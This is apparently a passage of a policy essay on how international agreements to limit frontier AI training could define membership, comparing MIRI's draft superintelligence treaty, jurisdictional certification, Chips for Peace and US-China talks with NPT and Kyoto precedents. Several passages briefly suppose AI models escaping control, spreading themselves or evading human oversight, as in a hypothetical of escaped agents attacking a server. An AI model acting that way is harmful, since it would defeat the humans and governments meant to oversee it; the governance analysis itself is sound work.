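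Other risks depend on the least careful participant. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer called these weakest-link problems and gave the example of a low-lying island where each citizen builds part of the sea wall. The lowest part determines whether the island floods. If one developer releases a model that helps people make a pandemic virus, or loses control of a model that then spreads by itself, restraint in every other country might not prevent the harm.

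Such a developer needs little compute compared with what exists. At 40% of peak speed, about 8,000 H100s could reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in a year. That is roughly 0.05% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total. The table below compares three agreements, using the known supercomputers of March 2025.

| Members | Capacity covered | Harm prevented if it grows with capacity outside | Can an outsider still train with 10^26 FLOP? |
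|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 75% | Yes, China easily |
| United States and China | 90% | 90% | Yes, a state with the EU's 50,000 H100 equivalents in two months |
| Every state except one with 10,000 H100s | About 99% | About 99% | Yes, in about ten months |

The last column exaggerates the danger somewhat. The outsider would have to use all its chips for one run and would need people who know how to train such a model. Companies have also released models above this size without a catastrophe, so a sensible limit for an agreement might be well above 10^26 FLOP, and fewer outsiders could reach it. But the limit would have to fall if developers learned to get the same abilities from less compute.

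Doubtful members do more damage in a weakest-link problem. Suppose five states can each cause the harm, each loses 4.5 by holding back, as before, and each receives a benefit of 5 only if all five hold back. None wants to leave, because the leaver would lose the benefit too. But if four are firm and the fifth will hold back with probability p, each of the four expects to gain 5p − 4.5, so they need to be 90% sure of the fifth, compared with 50% when contributions add up. If each state has the same independent doubt about all four others, it needs to be about 97% sure of each.

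These percentages depend on how bad the harm is. If avoiding it were worth 45 instead of 5, a 10% chance that the fifth state would hold back would be enough. A government that thinks a catastrophe is likely should therefore accept partners it does not fully trust, while one that thinks it unlikely will demand near certainty. Governments disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, so they will probably also disagree about how much doubt over membership to accept.

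Most real cases probably fall between the two models, because a capable outsider might or might not cause harm. If each of five outsiders has an independent 10% chance of causing harm over some period, the chance that at least one of them does is 41%. Recruiting four of them would cut that to 10%, which is well worth the effort even if the fifth never joins.

An agreement on catastrophic risks therefore needs certainty about whether a few important states belong more than it needs many members. Doubt about El Salvador's membership would do little harm as long as the country had few AI chips, but the same doubt about China could end the agreement. However, one large new data center campus could make an unimportant member important, so the agreement would have to settle that country's status before the chips arrived.

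### When to keep states out

A coalition may have reason to be selective about its members even if one outsider can defeat its agreement. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, suggest that states will restrict membership when members have strong incentives to cheat, or when they are unsure what other states want. They expect broader membership when the main difficulty is sharing out the gains, because a larger group can make more trades.

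A state could gain a lot by secretly training frontier AI past an agreed limit, and its rivals cannot easily tell whether it intends to. Both problems favor a small coalition with demanding entry conditions. A government planning to cheat would probably refuse to admit inspectors before it receives any benefits, so accepting that condition is some evidence that a government intends to comply. But a weakest-link agreement depends most on the states with the best opportunity to cheat. If members exclude China because they do not trust it, they lose the chance to inspect it.

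Restricting who receives the agreement's benefits therefore makes more sense than restricting who accepts its limits. Members could share safety tests or chips only with states that had passed an inspection, and still open the cap on training to any state with enough compute.

### Depth and breadth

An agreement is deep if it makes states do much more than they would have done without it. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little change in their behavior. In later work they argued that an agreement can go deeper if it starts with the states most willing to cooperate and admits others gradually, since a large founding group will include reluctant states that weaken the terms. On this view, negotiators have to choose between a deep agreement and one with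 many members.

Nordhaus's $100 club illustrates the trade-off between depth and breadth, because its ambition drove members away. Barrett accepts the trade-off but does not always prefer depth. He thinks a broad, shallow treaty may be better where the total cost of a given result falls as more countries take part, as with climate change.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replied that the trade-off comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. If a treaty can ask more of some members than of others, admitting a reluctant state need not weaken the commitments of keen ones. Iverson (2024) applies a similar idea to Nordhaus's club by adding a second tier of countries, which must set their carbon price at a fixed fraction of the first tier's average or face tariffs. In his model the stable first tier consists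 of only the United States and the EU, yet the world cuts emissions four and a half times as much as it would without coordination, though still only a third of the efficient amount.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested the trade-off on more than 200 global environmental treaties. They divided depth into separate features and examined how each related to the number of countries that joined. Treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer members, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not seem to deter countries. Treaties that offered assistance or had procedures for settling disputes attracted more members.

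These results are encouraging for an AI agreement with inspections, but they may not carry over. Environmental monitoring often consists of reports from governments, which are much less intrusive than foreign inspectors in a data centre. Negotiators also tend to leave out enforcement provisions that they expect important states to reject, so the treaties in the sample may contain only mild ones. The finding on specific obligations is less encouraging, because a cap on training compute is a very specific obligation. It suggests that vague duties do bring in members, but they also make it harder to say what those members have agreed to do.

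Barrett would split a difficult agreement into parts. He criticises the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, for putting carbon dioxide and several industrial gases under one set of limits. A separate agreement could have controlled the industrial gases with trade measures like those of the Montreal Protocol, but the combined treaty could be only as strong as the part that was hardest to enforce. Governments could likewise track chips under one agreement, which a few producing countries could carry out, and inspect training runs under another, which would need every country with large data centres.

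Different duties for different members would also help with AI, up to a point. Kenya would not need an agency to inspect data centres it does not have, and a country that only runs finished models could have lighter duties than one that trains them. But a state with 50,000 H100s that joins on terms letting it train above everyone else's limit is as dangerous as a non-party.

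## Who belongs in proposed agreements on frontier AI

Proposals for an agreement on frontier AI differ on who has to join first. Some require both the United States and China from the beginning, some start with America's allies, and some would go ahead without either leading state. They also differ on who may join later, what members receive, and what happens to countries that stay out. The most detailed proposal, and the harshest towards outsiders, is the draft treaty that researchers at MIRI published in November 2025.

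### Two founders with a veto

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping the most advanced AI development, possibly for decades. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The states that join would form a coalition with an Executive Council that sets policy and a Coalition Technical Body of specialists who track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits.

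The Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose would initially have two members, the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only these two countries stopped, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore want every country covered, but they think the United States and China could bring in nearly all the others. They also keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly.

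The council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. The one exception is that the body's director-general can change the compute limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

Parties outside the council have much less say. The council can invite some of them to its debates, but they don't vote. They can recommend amendments, which the council may ignore. Any amendment the council adopts takes effect for every party, so a country like Brazil could ratify one set of duties and later be bound by another it never agreed to. In return, only council members pay for the coalition's regular budget.

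The draft also gives the United States and China some powers by name. Suppose a university in Brazil wants to train a medium-sized model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Brazil must report the run in advance, including all the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector must then both be on site and approve the run in writing. If India later joined the council, it would get a veto over the technical body but not an inspector in Brazil, unless the council also amended that article.

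### The limits on training and chips

The draft's limits are far below those in current law:

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any other training run | Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and may be monitored |
| Group of connected chips | More than 16 H100 equivalents | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

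The ban on new training runs would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that level. Owners could keep using those models but could not train them much further. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

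Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They set a low limit on training compute because they don't know how much makes a model dangerous. Sixteen H100s at full speed need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24, so someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could not easily break the ban. The cluster limit of sixteen H100s, or about 253,000 TPP, is strict even by the standards of export controls. The American data-centre rule of November 2026 starts at 12,000,000 TPP.

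Compute limits alone would not work for long. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. The draft therefore also bans research that makes general AI more capable.

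At first the coalition needs the states with large data centres, but if research continued outside it, states with a few hundred chips would eventually matter too. Each party must enforce the chip rules within its jurisdiction, while the research ban also applies to its people abroad. If France joined, for example, a French researcher could not legally help a banned project in a country that had never joined.

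### Joining and leaving

The draft has no article on accession or entry into force, though it sets deadlines that run from the day it takes effect. Each party has 120 days from then to find its large clusters and move them into declared facilities, a deadline that would already have passed for a country that joined three years later.

Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration and expect governments to negotiate the details. If governments signed it without adding these clauses, the default rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would probably apply. The treaty would take effect only once every state that had negotiated it consented to be bound, and other states could join later only if all the parties agreed. If 50 states negotiated the treaty, any one of them could block it from taking effect, compared with 44 for the test-ban treaty.

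The rules for leaving are much better defined. A party can withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, a standard formula in arms-control treaties. But during those months it must either hand over its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to an arrangement the council approves or permanently disable them. After leaving, it can still face sanctions or force if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

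These terms are meant to keep countries from doing what North Korea did when it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and built weapons. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea, and they mention stronger options, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips.

The exit rules would be hardest to apply to the two founders. If the United States gave notice of withdrawal, it would have to dismantle or surrender most of the world's known AI computing power within a year. It would apparently keep its council seat and veto during that year, because the draft does not suspend either.

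### Chips for members and pressure on outsiders

Under the draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. In a later post, MIRI's governance team suggested further rewards for members, including access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial projects and technical help for poorer countries. The chips would stay in monitored facilities, so a member could not easily use them to break the limits.

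Non-party countries would receive no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. The post also suggests that members ban imports of AI services developed in those countries. Otherwise, companies there could undercut competitors that pay for safety and inspections, and those competitors might lobby their own governments not to join. The coalition would also have to pay to monitor non-parties, even those with no dangerous project.

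MIRI thinks the chip ban could work because few companies make the essential parts. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies from South Korea and the United States dominate high-bandwidth memory. Old chips also wear out, so an outsider's stock would shrink. The ban's success depends heavily on the participation of China, the country best placed to build a separate supply chain.

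If sanctions and diplomacy fail, the draft authorises "protective actions". A party may sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. The party must have credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence, use force only as a last resort, and publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop. The other parties promise not to treat such an attack as aggression.

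A country that never joined has made no such promise. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have long disputed whether a state may strike before an attack, and a training run would not usually count as an armed attack. The draft also presumes that unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. If a non-party used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a translation model, a member could invoke that presumption against it, even though the public can already download models trained with more compute.

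A state that did not join would therefore still not be free to do as it liked. This explains how Scher and colleagues can say a halt must extend to all countries while MIRI's post says partial adoption would not defeat it. They want every country to observe the limits, whether or not it has agreed to them.

### Objections to MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues concede that neither leading government wants such a treaty. They think that understanding the risk would change leaders' minds, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the sacrifices. A government that puts the chance much lower, or that expects AI companies to solve the safety problems as they go, has little reason to accept the treaty. The United States would also be giving up its lead in AI.

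The draft could fail even between two willing governments, because each can block an inspection of itself. If the United States suspects a hidden data centre in China, the council, which includes China, must approve a challenge inspection by consensus. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council's members vote to stop it.

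Each founder would keep its own intelligence services, and the technical body must give both founders everything it learns. But if the United States found evidence of a secret Chinese project and China vetoed the inspection, the United States would have to choose between tolerating the project, leaving the treaty and taking protective action against a nuclear power. It would be safer to let an inspection go ahead unless most members objected, though this would need a larger council.

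Ordinary members have a different complaint. They would have to open their data centres to American and Chinese inspectors but could not make the council approve an inspection in either country. The NPT also treats states unequally, and nearly every state has accepted it. But its parties can vote on amendments, while MIRI's draft gives ordinary members no vote.

Critics may also fear a system that tracks chips and researchers and restricts what people may study. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse it, but reply that superintelligence would be worse, since between one and ten people might otherwise control it. This argument depends on superintelligence being close, so it will not persuade critics who think it is far off and see only the surveillance.

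### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a less intrusive form of regulation, in which an international organisation would set minimum standards and certify whether each jurisdiction enforces them. It would not certify individual companies or models. States could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions.

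The model comes partly from aviation, where a UN agency audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and partly from the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of jurisdictions with weak controls on money laundering. These systems need relatively few inspectors because national regulators do most of the supervision.

No particular state has to join first, but the trade penalty is weak until some large markets adopt it. Any state can qualify later by meeting the standards, whatever its political system. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state might have to apply both the import and export restrictions to be certified. Each new member would then make staying out more expensive, as in the Montreal Protocol.

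As AI spreads through the economy, the import ban would have the same problem as the ban that the Montreal Protocol's parties dropped. If an engineer in an uncertified country used a chatbot to design a pump, a customs officer could not detect this by inspecting the pump. Certified states could instead ban all imports from uncertified countries, at great cost to themselves, or ban only AI services and products that openly contain AI. The narrower ban seems the most practical option, but it would put little pressure on a country that exports mainly oil or clothing.

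Certification also requires deciding which jurisdiction is responsible for a model. If a San Francisco company trains a model in Malaysia, Malaysia's certificate is of little use unless Malaysia supervises foreign developers, and California's regulators cannot enter the data centre. The organisation could close this gap by requiring both jurisdictions to be certified, but a company might then lose access to its markets because of a failure by a government it had no influence over.

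The proposal covers only civilian AI, which makes it easier for governments to accept. But this leaves out military laboratories that train general-purpose models, so a state could escape coverage by moving a civilian project into one.

### Chips for Peace and the nuclear model

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposes a coalition that would start with the United States and its allies. Members would commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing its benefits, and stopping non-members from undercutting these efforts.

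The third commitment relies on the allies' control of the chip supply chain, so the first members would have to include the places that make the essential parts, especially the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Other countries could join later to gain access to chips and AI systems if they accepted the safety rules.

Pax Silica already brings some of these states together, but its members have not made O'Keefe's first commitment, which is to regulate frontier developers at home. That commitment matters for credibility as well as safety. If the allies denied China chips in the name of safety while letting their own companies train without limits, Beijing could fairly say that their real aim was to stay ahead.

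Even if the allies regulated themselves well, China would probably remain a capable outsider with its own chips. Chips for Peace could slow China down and might later persuade it to negotiate. But export controls also give China a reason to build a supply chain that the allies cannot restrict, and the allies would have much less to offer once China had one.

A proposal from July 2025 would divide frontier AI governance among an inspectorate like the IAEA, a treaty like the NPT, and a partnership led by the United States. This would let a government accept some duties but not others. For example, a country that distrusted American leadership could admit inspectors but stay out of the partnership.

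It would also give countries several kinds of membership. India, for example, belongs to the IAEA but is not a party to the NPT, so whether it is "in" the nuclear regime depends on which part of the regime is meant. An AI inspectorate would need to know which agreement allowed it into each data centre.

An NPT for AI would also need a test for sorting states into classes. Under the NPT, a state counts as a nuclear-weapon state only if it made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. An AI treaty could similarly count a state as a frontier state if someone had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP there before a fixed date. Its drafters would again have to choose between the place of training and the developer's headquarters.

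A fixed date prevents countries from changing class by building another data centre. But it would reward whoever trained large models first, and give other countries a reason to rush to train their own in the months before the deadline.

### Coalitions without China, or without either leader

A coalition of democracies would choose its members by political system. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described one in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The coalition would secure the chip supply chain, develop AI quickly and deny rivals the means to catch up. Its members would use their lead to gain military superiority, but would also offer AI's benefits to a growing number of countries that supported them.

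The argument for it is that someone will probably build very powerful AI, and that it would be much worse if an authoritarian government did so first. Members with similar institutions may also find it easier to share secrets and trust one another's regulators.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence, attacked the idea in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), arguing that winning the race is worthless if nobody can control the result. Scher and colleagues reject the strategy for much the same reason. The disagreement is mainly about whether a lead would give democracies enough time to make AI safe. A two-year lead would help if they spent one of those years on safety, but not if they spent both trying to stay ahead.

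Deciding who qualifies would also be difficult. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden classifies India as an electoral autocracy, while the Economist Intelligence Unit calls it a flawed democracy. The United Arab Emirates is not a democracy by any usual measure but is becoming an important place for data centres. The coalition could admit it anyway, but it would then be choosing members for their usefulness rather than for being democracies. An election could also change whether a member qualified, even if it still had the same number of chips.

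Other proposals would let middle powers start a coalition while the United States and China refuse to join. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Amadori, Alfour and colleagues argue that such a coalition could grow until it was strong enough to deter even the leading states.

The middle powers would not achieve much by limiting their own training, since all countries other than the United States and China together had only about 10% of known AI supercomputing capacity in March 2025. For leverage, they would have to rely on what those two countries need from them, such as Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory.

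Middle powers have leverage over future chips but little over the chips already installed. The United States could also retaliate, since ASML's machines contain American parts and several likely members depend on American troops for defence. A smaller aim seems more plausible. Middle powers could agree on inspections and incident reporting among themselves, test whether the methods work, and have a text ready if one of the leading AI powers became interested. They would need only a list of founders and a rule for admitting others, not a precise definition of a middle power.

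### What the United States and China have agreed

Actual agreements between the two leading states are much more modest. An earlier attempt at talks, in Geneva in May 2024, suffered because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

President Trump and President Xi agreed in May 2026 to start new talks. Before the first meeting, the consultant Paul Triolo expected officials to try to settle basic terms such as what defines a frontier model, as Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported. In September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their announcements, which ChinaTechNews.com's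 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, did not even use the same name for the technology:

| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
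| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese text kept the ordinary term. Trump prefers the new one because he thinks "artificial" suggests that the intelligence is fake.

For now the difference is mostly about branding, since the White House uses the new term for AI in general, but it could cause trouble in a treaty. In MIRI's draft, superintelligence means something that could destroy humanity and that nobody has yet built. If a treaty covered "SI incidents" without defining them, one government could later argue that an escaped coding agent was not superintelligent and so did not have to be reported. A definition that applied equally to both language versions would prevent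 this, whatever name the governments chose.

The announcement of the channel also leaves open which incidents each government must report. For example, an American company's AI agents might escape from a data centre in Malaysia and attack a server in Shanghai. The United States has authority over the company and Malaysia has authority over the building, but Malaysia is not in the dialogue.

In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said they were still setting up the incident channel.

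Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and said that AI must always stay under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account also included a joint pledge to cooperate more on AI. The White House had not published its own account when the first analyses appeared.

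CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump told leaders at the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. These statements are compatible if he wants an understanding between the two governments but no international body. The next day, he described the United States and China as the only leading players and said that they could create safeguards together, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

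The most specific commitment came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this commitment. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account but much more general. Without a text, nobody can say whether "involved" means that an officer must approve each strike or only supervise a system that chooses its own targets.

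BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, reporting that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. No official text or major news agency has confirmed this, so the report is not good evidence of an agreement. It also does not specify what the guardrails would require or which companies they would cover.

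The dialogue resembles the early stages of MIRI's plan. Scher and colleagues would begin with a joint declaration by the two leaders and some information sharing, followed by secure channels between senior officials and advance notice of large training runs. Limits and inspections would come later. The governments have announced a channel but not advance notice of training runs, and Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CNA quotes the economist Guo Shan, who thinks safety talks have probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She also thinks divisions in Washington have left Beijing unsure whom to talk to.

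### How each design would classify Malaysia

In a variation on the earlier example, an American company owns 100,000 H100s in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer in Shenzhen. Each agreement design would require different records to establish whether Malaysia is inside the agreement.

| Design | What officials would need to know | Where doubt could arise |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Whether the treaty is in force for Malaysia, and where its large clusters are | Malaysia has signed but not ratified |
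| Jurisdictional certification | Whether Malaysia has a valid certificate | Malaysia supervises local companies but not the American owner |
| Chips for Peace | Whether the members have admitted Malaysia and checked its safety rules | Malaysia follows the rules but rents to a non-member's developer |
| Separate inspectorate and treaty | Which of the agreements Malaysia has joined, and in which class | Malaysia accepts inspectors but not the limits |
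| Coalition of democracies | Whether Malaysia meets the political test | Ratings disagree, or an election changes them |
| Middle-power coalition | Whether the founders have admitted Malaysia | Malaysia joins, but both the owner and the user come from outside |

MIRI's draft would need the clearest answer about who is a member, because a mistake could lead to an attack. At peak speed, those chips could reach the draft's limit for new training runs in under three hours. A member that thought Malaysia was outside the treaty could demand that it give up the chips, while Malaysia might believe that its signature entitled it to keep them. The treaty would need an official record of the date on which each state became bound, and a rule for the months between signing and ratifying.

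Under certification, an out-of-date list would be less dangerous but could still disrupt trade. If Malaysia lost its certificate, importers would need to know whether the ban covered a model that the Shenzhen developer had finished training three days earlier. The certifying body could solve this by dating each decision and giving companies a fixed period to adjust.

Malaysia is clearly outside the US–China dialogue, although the two governments inside it would need its consent to inspect the data centre.

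## Whether unclear membership has weakened agreements in practice

In the five-state model, which simplifies Barrett's work, doubt about one state's membership can be enough to make the other four abandon the agreement. The best evidence on whether this happens in practice comes from older treaties, because no AI agreement has yet required its members to forgo anything as costly as a large training run.

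An agreement can also fail for reasons unrelated to its membership. Suppose France signs an agreement to cap training runs and a French company then exceeds the cap. If France had not ratified the agreement, and the other members disagreed about whether the cap applied to it, its membership was unclear. If the text only encouraged members to respect the cap, the commitment was weak. If France had ratified a binding cap and let the company exceed it anyway, France defected. A clearer list of members would have helped only in the first case.

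It is unclear whether North Korea is a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Nuclear exporters' treatment of India makes it unclear which class of state it belongs to. Most AI declarations leave it unclear what members have to do.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's fixed date

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and divides its parties into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire such weapons and accept IAEA inspections of their nuclear material. Five states count as nuclear-weapon states because they had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China.

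The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon states makes most later cases easy to classify. India first tested a device in 1974, seven years after the cutoff, so it could join only by giving up nuclear weapons, and it has never joined. South Africa secretly built six weapons, dismantled them and joined in 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons.

The break-up of the Soviet Union was a harder case, because Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet warheads on their territory. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, argued for a time that his country qualified as a nuclear-weapon state because the Soviet Union had tested weapons there since 1949. He attributed the tests to the place where they happened instead of the government that conducted them.

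In May 1992 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons. Ukraine's parliament tried to exempt the country from this promise in 1993, and Ukraine joined only in December 1994, after obtaining security assurances and compensation. Doubt about whether Ukraine counted as a nuclear-weapon state gave it an argument to bargain with, but it bargained because it feared Russia and was short of money. A clearer definition would probably not have changed either of those reasons.

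### North Korea since 2003

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1993, after IAEA inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, it announced that it would withdraw. The treaty requires three months' notice, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before that period ended. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and that it needed to give only one more day's notice.

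The other parties have never decided whether North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty was valid. Some governments hold that North Korea had to give a new three months' notice, or that a state cannot escape the consequences of a violation by leaving. At the treaty's review meetings, the chair has kept North Korea's nameplate so that nobody has to decide whether to put it on a table. Published counts of the treaty's parties vary between 190 and 191 because North Korea's status is unresolved.

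It is hard to find any harm caused by the doubt over whether North Korea is still in the NPT. North Korea had already defected while it was unquestionably a party, by starting a weapons programme, and the IAEA's board found it in breach in 1993. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the UN Security Council ordered it to abandon its weapons and imposed sanctions. The Council's orders bind every UN member, so they applied whether or not North Korea was still in the NPT. No other party withdrew from the treaty in the next two decades.

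The doubt may still matter for the next state that wants to leave. That state could give notice, suspend it after 89 days, revive it years later and cite North Korea as a precedent. The other parties would have no decision of their own to cite against it. MIRI's draft treaty has a similar weakness, since a founder could suspend its 12-month notice of withdrawal just before it had to give up its chips.

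### The exemption for India

India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets non-binding guidelines for nuclear trade. Since 1992, its members have agreed in these guidelines not to sell reactors or fuel to a country without IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, unless it is one of the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states.

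On 6 September 2008 the group's 45 members agreed to exempt India, largely because the United States wanted them to. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, under safeguards, and repeated an earlier promise not to test nuclear weapons. It became the only country that could buy reactors and fuel like a country that had given up nuclear weapons, without giving up its own.

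The exemption was clear about ordinary sales, but not about further nuclear tests or sensitive technology. The members said they would consult one another if India tested again, but did not say that trade would stop. In 2011 the group decided that buyers of enrichment and reprocessing equipment should be parties to the NPT, and India complained that this took back part of what the exemption had given it.

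Pakistan reacted more strongly. It asked for the same treatment but did not get it. From 2009 it blocked negotiations on a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons, citing the exemption as one reason. It argued that India could now run its civilian reactors on imported uranium and save its own for bombs. China then agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan. It claimed they were covered by an agreement that predated its joining the suppliers' group in 2004. The United States and other members doubted this.

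Among these cases, Pakistan's behaviour is the best evidence that a change in one country's status led another to cooperate less. But India's status was clear to Pakistan, which resented what India had received. Pakistan also had military reasons to keep producing material, whatever the suppliers did. An AI coalition that sold chips to one non-party as a favour should expect that country's rival to ask for the same terms, however clearly the coalition defined the exception.

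The exemption also had a benefit, because it gave inspectors regular access to Indian reactors that they could not have visited before. India had refused the NPT's clear terms for forty years.

### Kyoto's clear list and the emissions that moved

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, it was always clear which countries had a binding emission target. An annex lists the countries with targets by name. The protocol gave 37 industrialised countries and the EU a target for 2008 to 2012, on average about 5% below their 1990 emissions. China, India and other developing countries had none. The United States was on the list but never ratified, and Canada withdrew with effect from December 2012.

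In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), the economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr tested whether emissions moved between countries that accepted a binding target and countries that did not. They used data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007 to calculate each country's domestic emissions and its carbon footprint, which is domestic emissions plus those from making its imports, minus those from making its exports. They then compared how both measures changed in the two groups.

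Governments that were already cutting emissions may have been more willing to ratify, so a simple comparison of countries with and without targets could mislead. Aichele and Felbermayr therefore used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept a target. Governments that favor multilateral treaties tend to join the court and accept targets, but joining the court should not affect emissions.

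They found that a Kyoto target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7% but did not change its carbon footprint, which counts the emissions caused by the goods it consumes. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. A later study by the same economists, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), examined trade between pairs of countries in 12 industries and found that countries with targets imported about 8% more embodied carbon from countries without them.

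The size of the effect is uncertain. The data end in 2007, the year before the targets took effect, so they record how countries prepared for the limits. China also joined the WTO in December 2001, shortly before many countries ratified Kyoto, and its exports then grew very fast. The comparison with countries without targets removes some of the influence of this growth, but not all of it if Europe's trade with China grew unusually fast for reasons unrelated to Kyoto.

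Still, it was clear which countries had targets under Kyoto. The problem was that the list left out countries whose emissions were about to grow quickly. China became the world's largest emitter around 2006, before the targets applied. Leakage happened because production was cheaper in countries without targets, and a clear list may have helped companies see where to go. Leakage could happen faster with AI, because developers can avoid a cap on training by renting chips in a non-party, without building a factory there.

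### Four AI summits

The series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 provides four texts to compare. All are non-binding.

| Text | Who endorsed it | United States | China | Commitments on frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Study the risks together and make national policies |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Develop shared thresholds for severe risk |
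| Paris statement, February 2025 | More than 60 countries | No | Yes | No shared thresholds |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations | Yes | Yes | Voluntary initiatives only |

The commitments became weaker as the list of supporters grew, but only after Seoul. The Seoul statement had about as many supporters as the Bletchley Declaration, and its commitments were more demanding. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers wanted proposals on when a model's abilities would pose severe risks, for example by helping someone make chemical weapons or by evading human oversight. They planned to discuss these proposals before the Paris summit. The Paris statement set no such thresholds, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the New Delhi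 text contained no concrete commitments.

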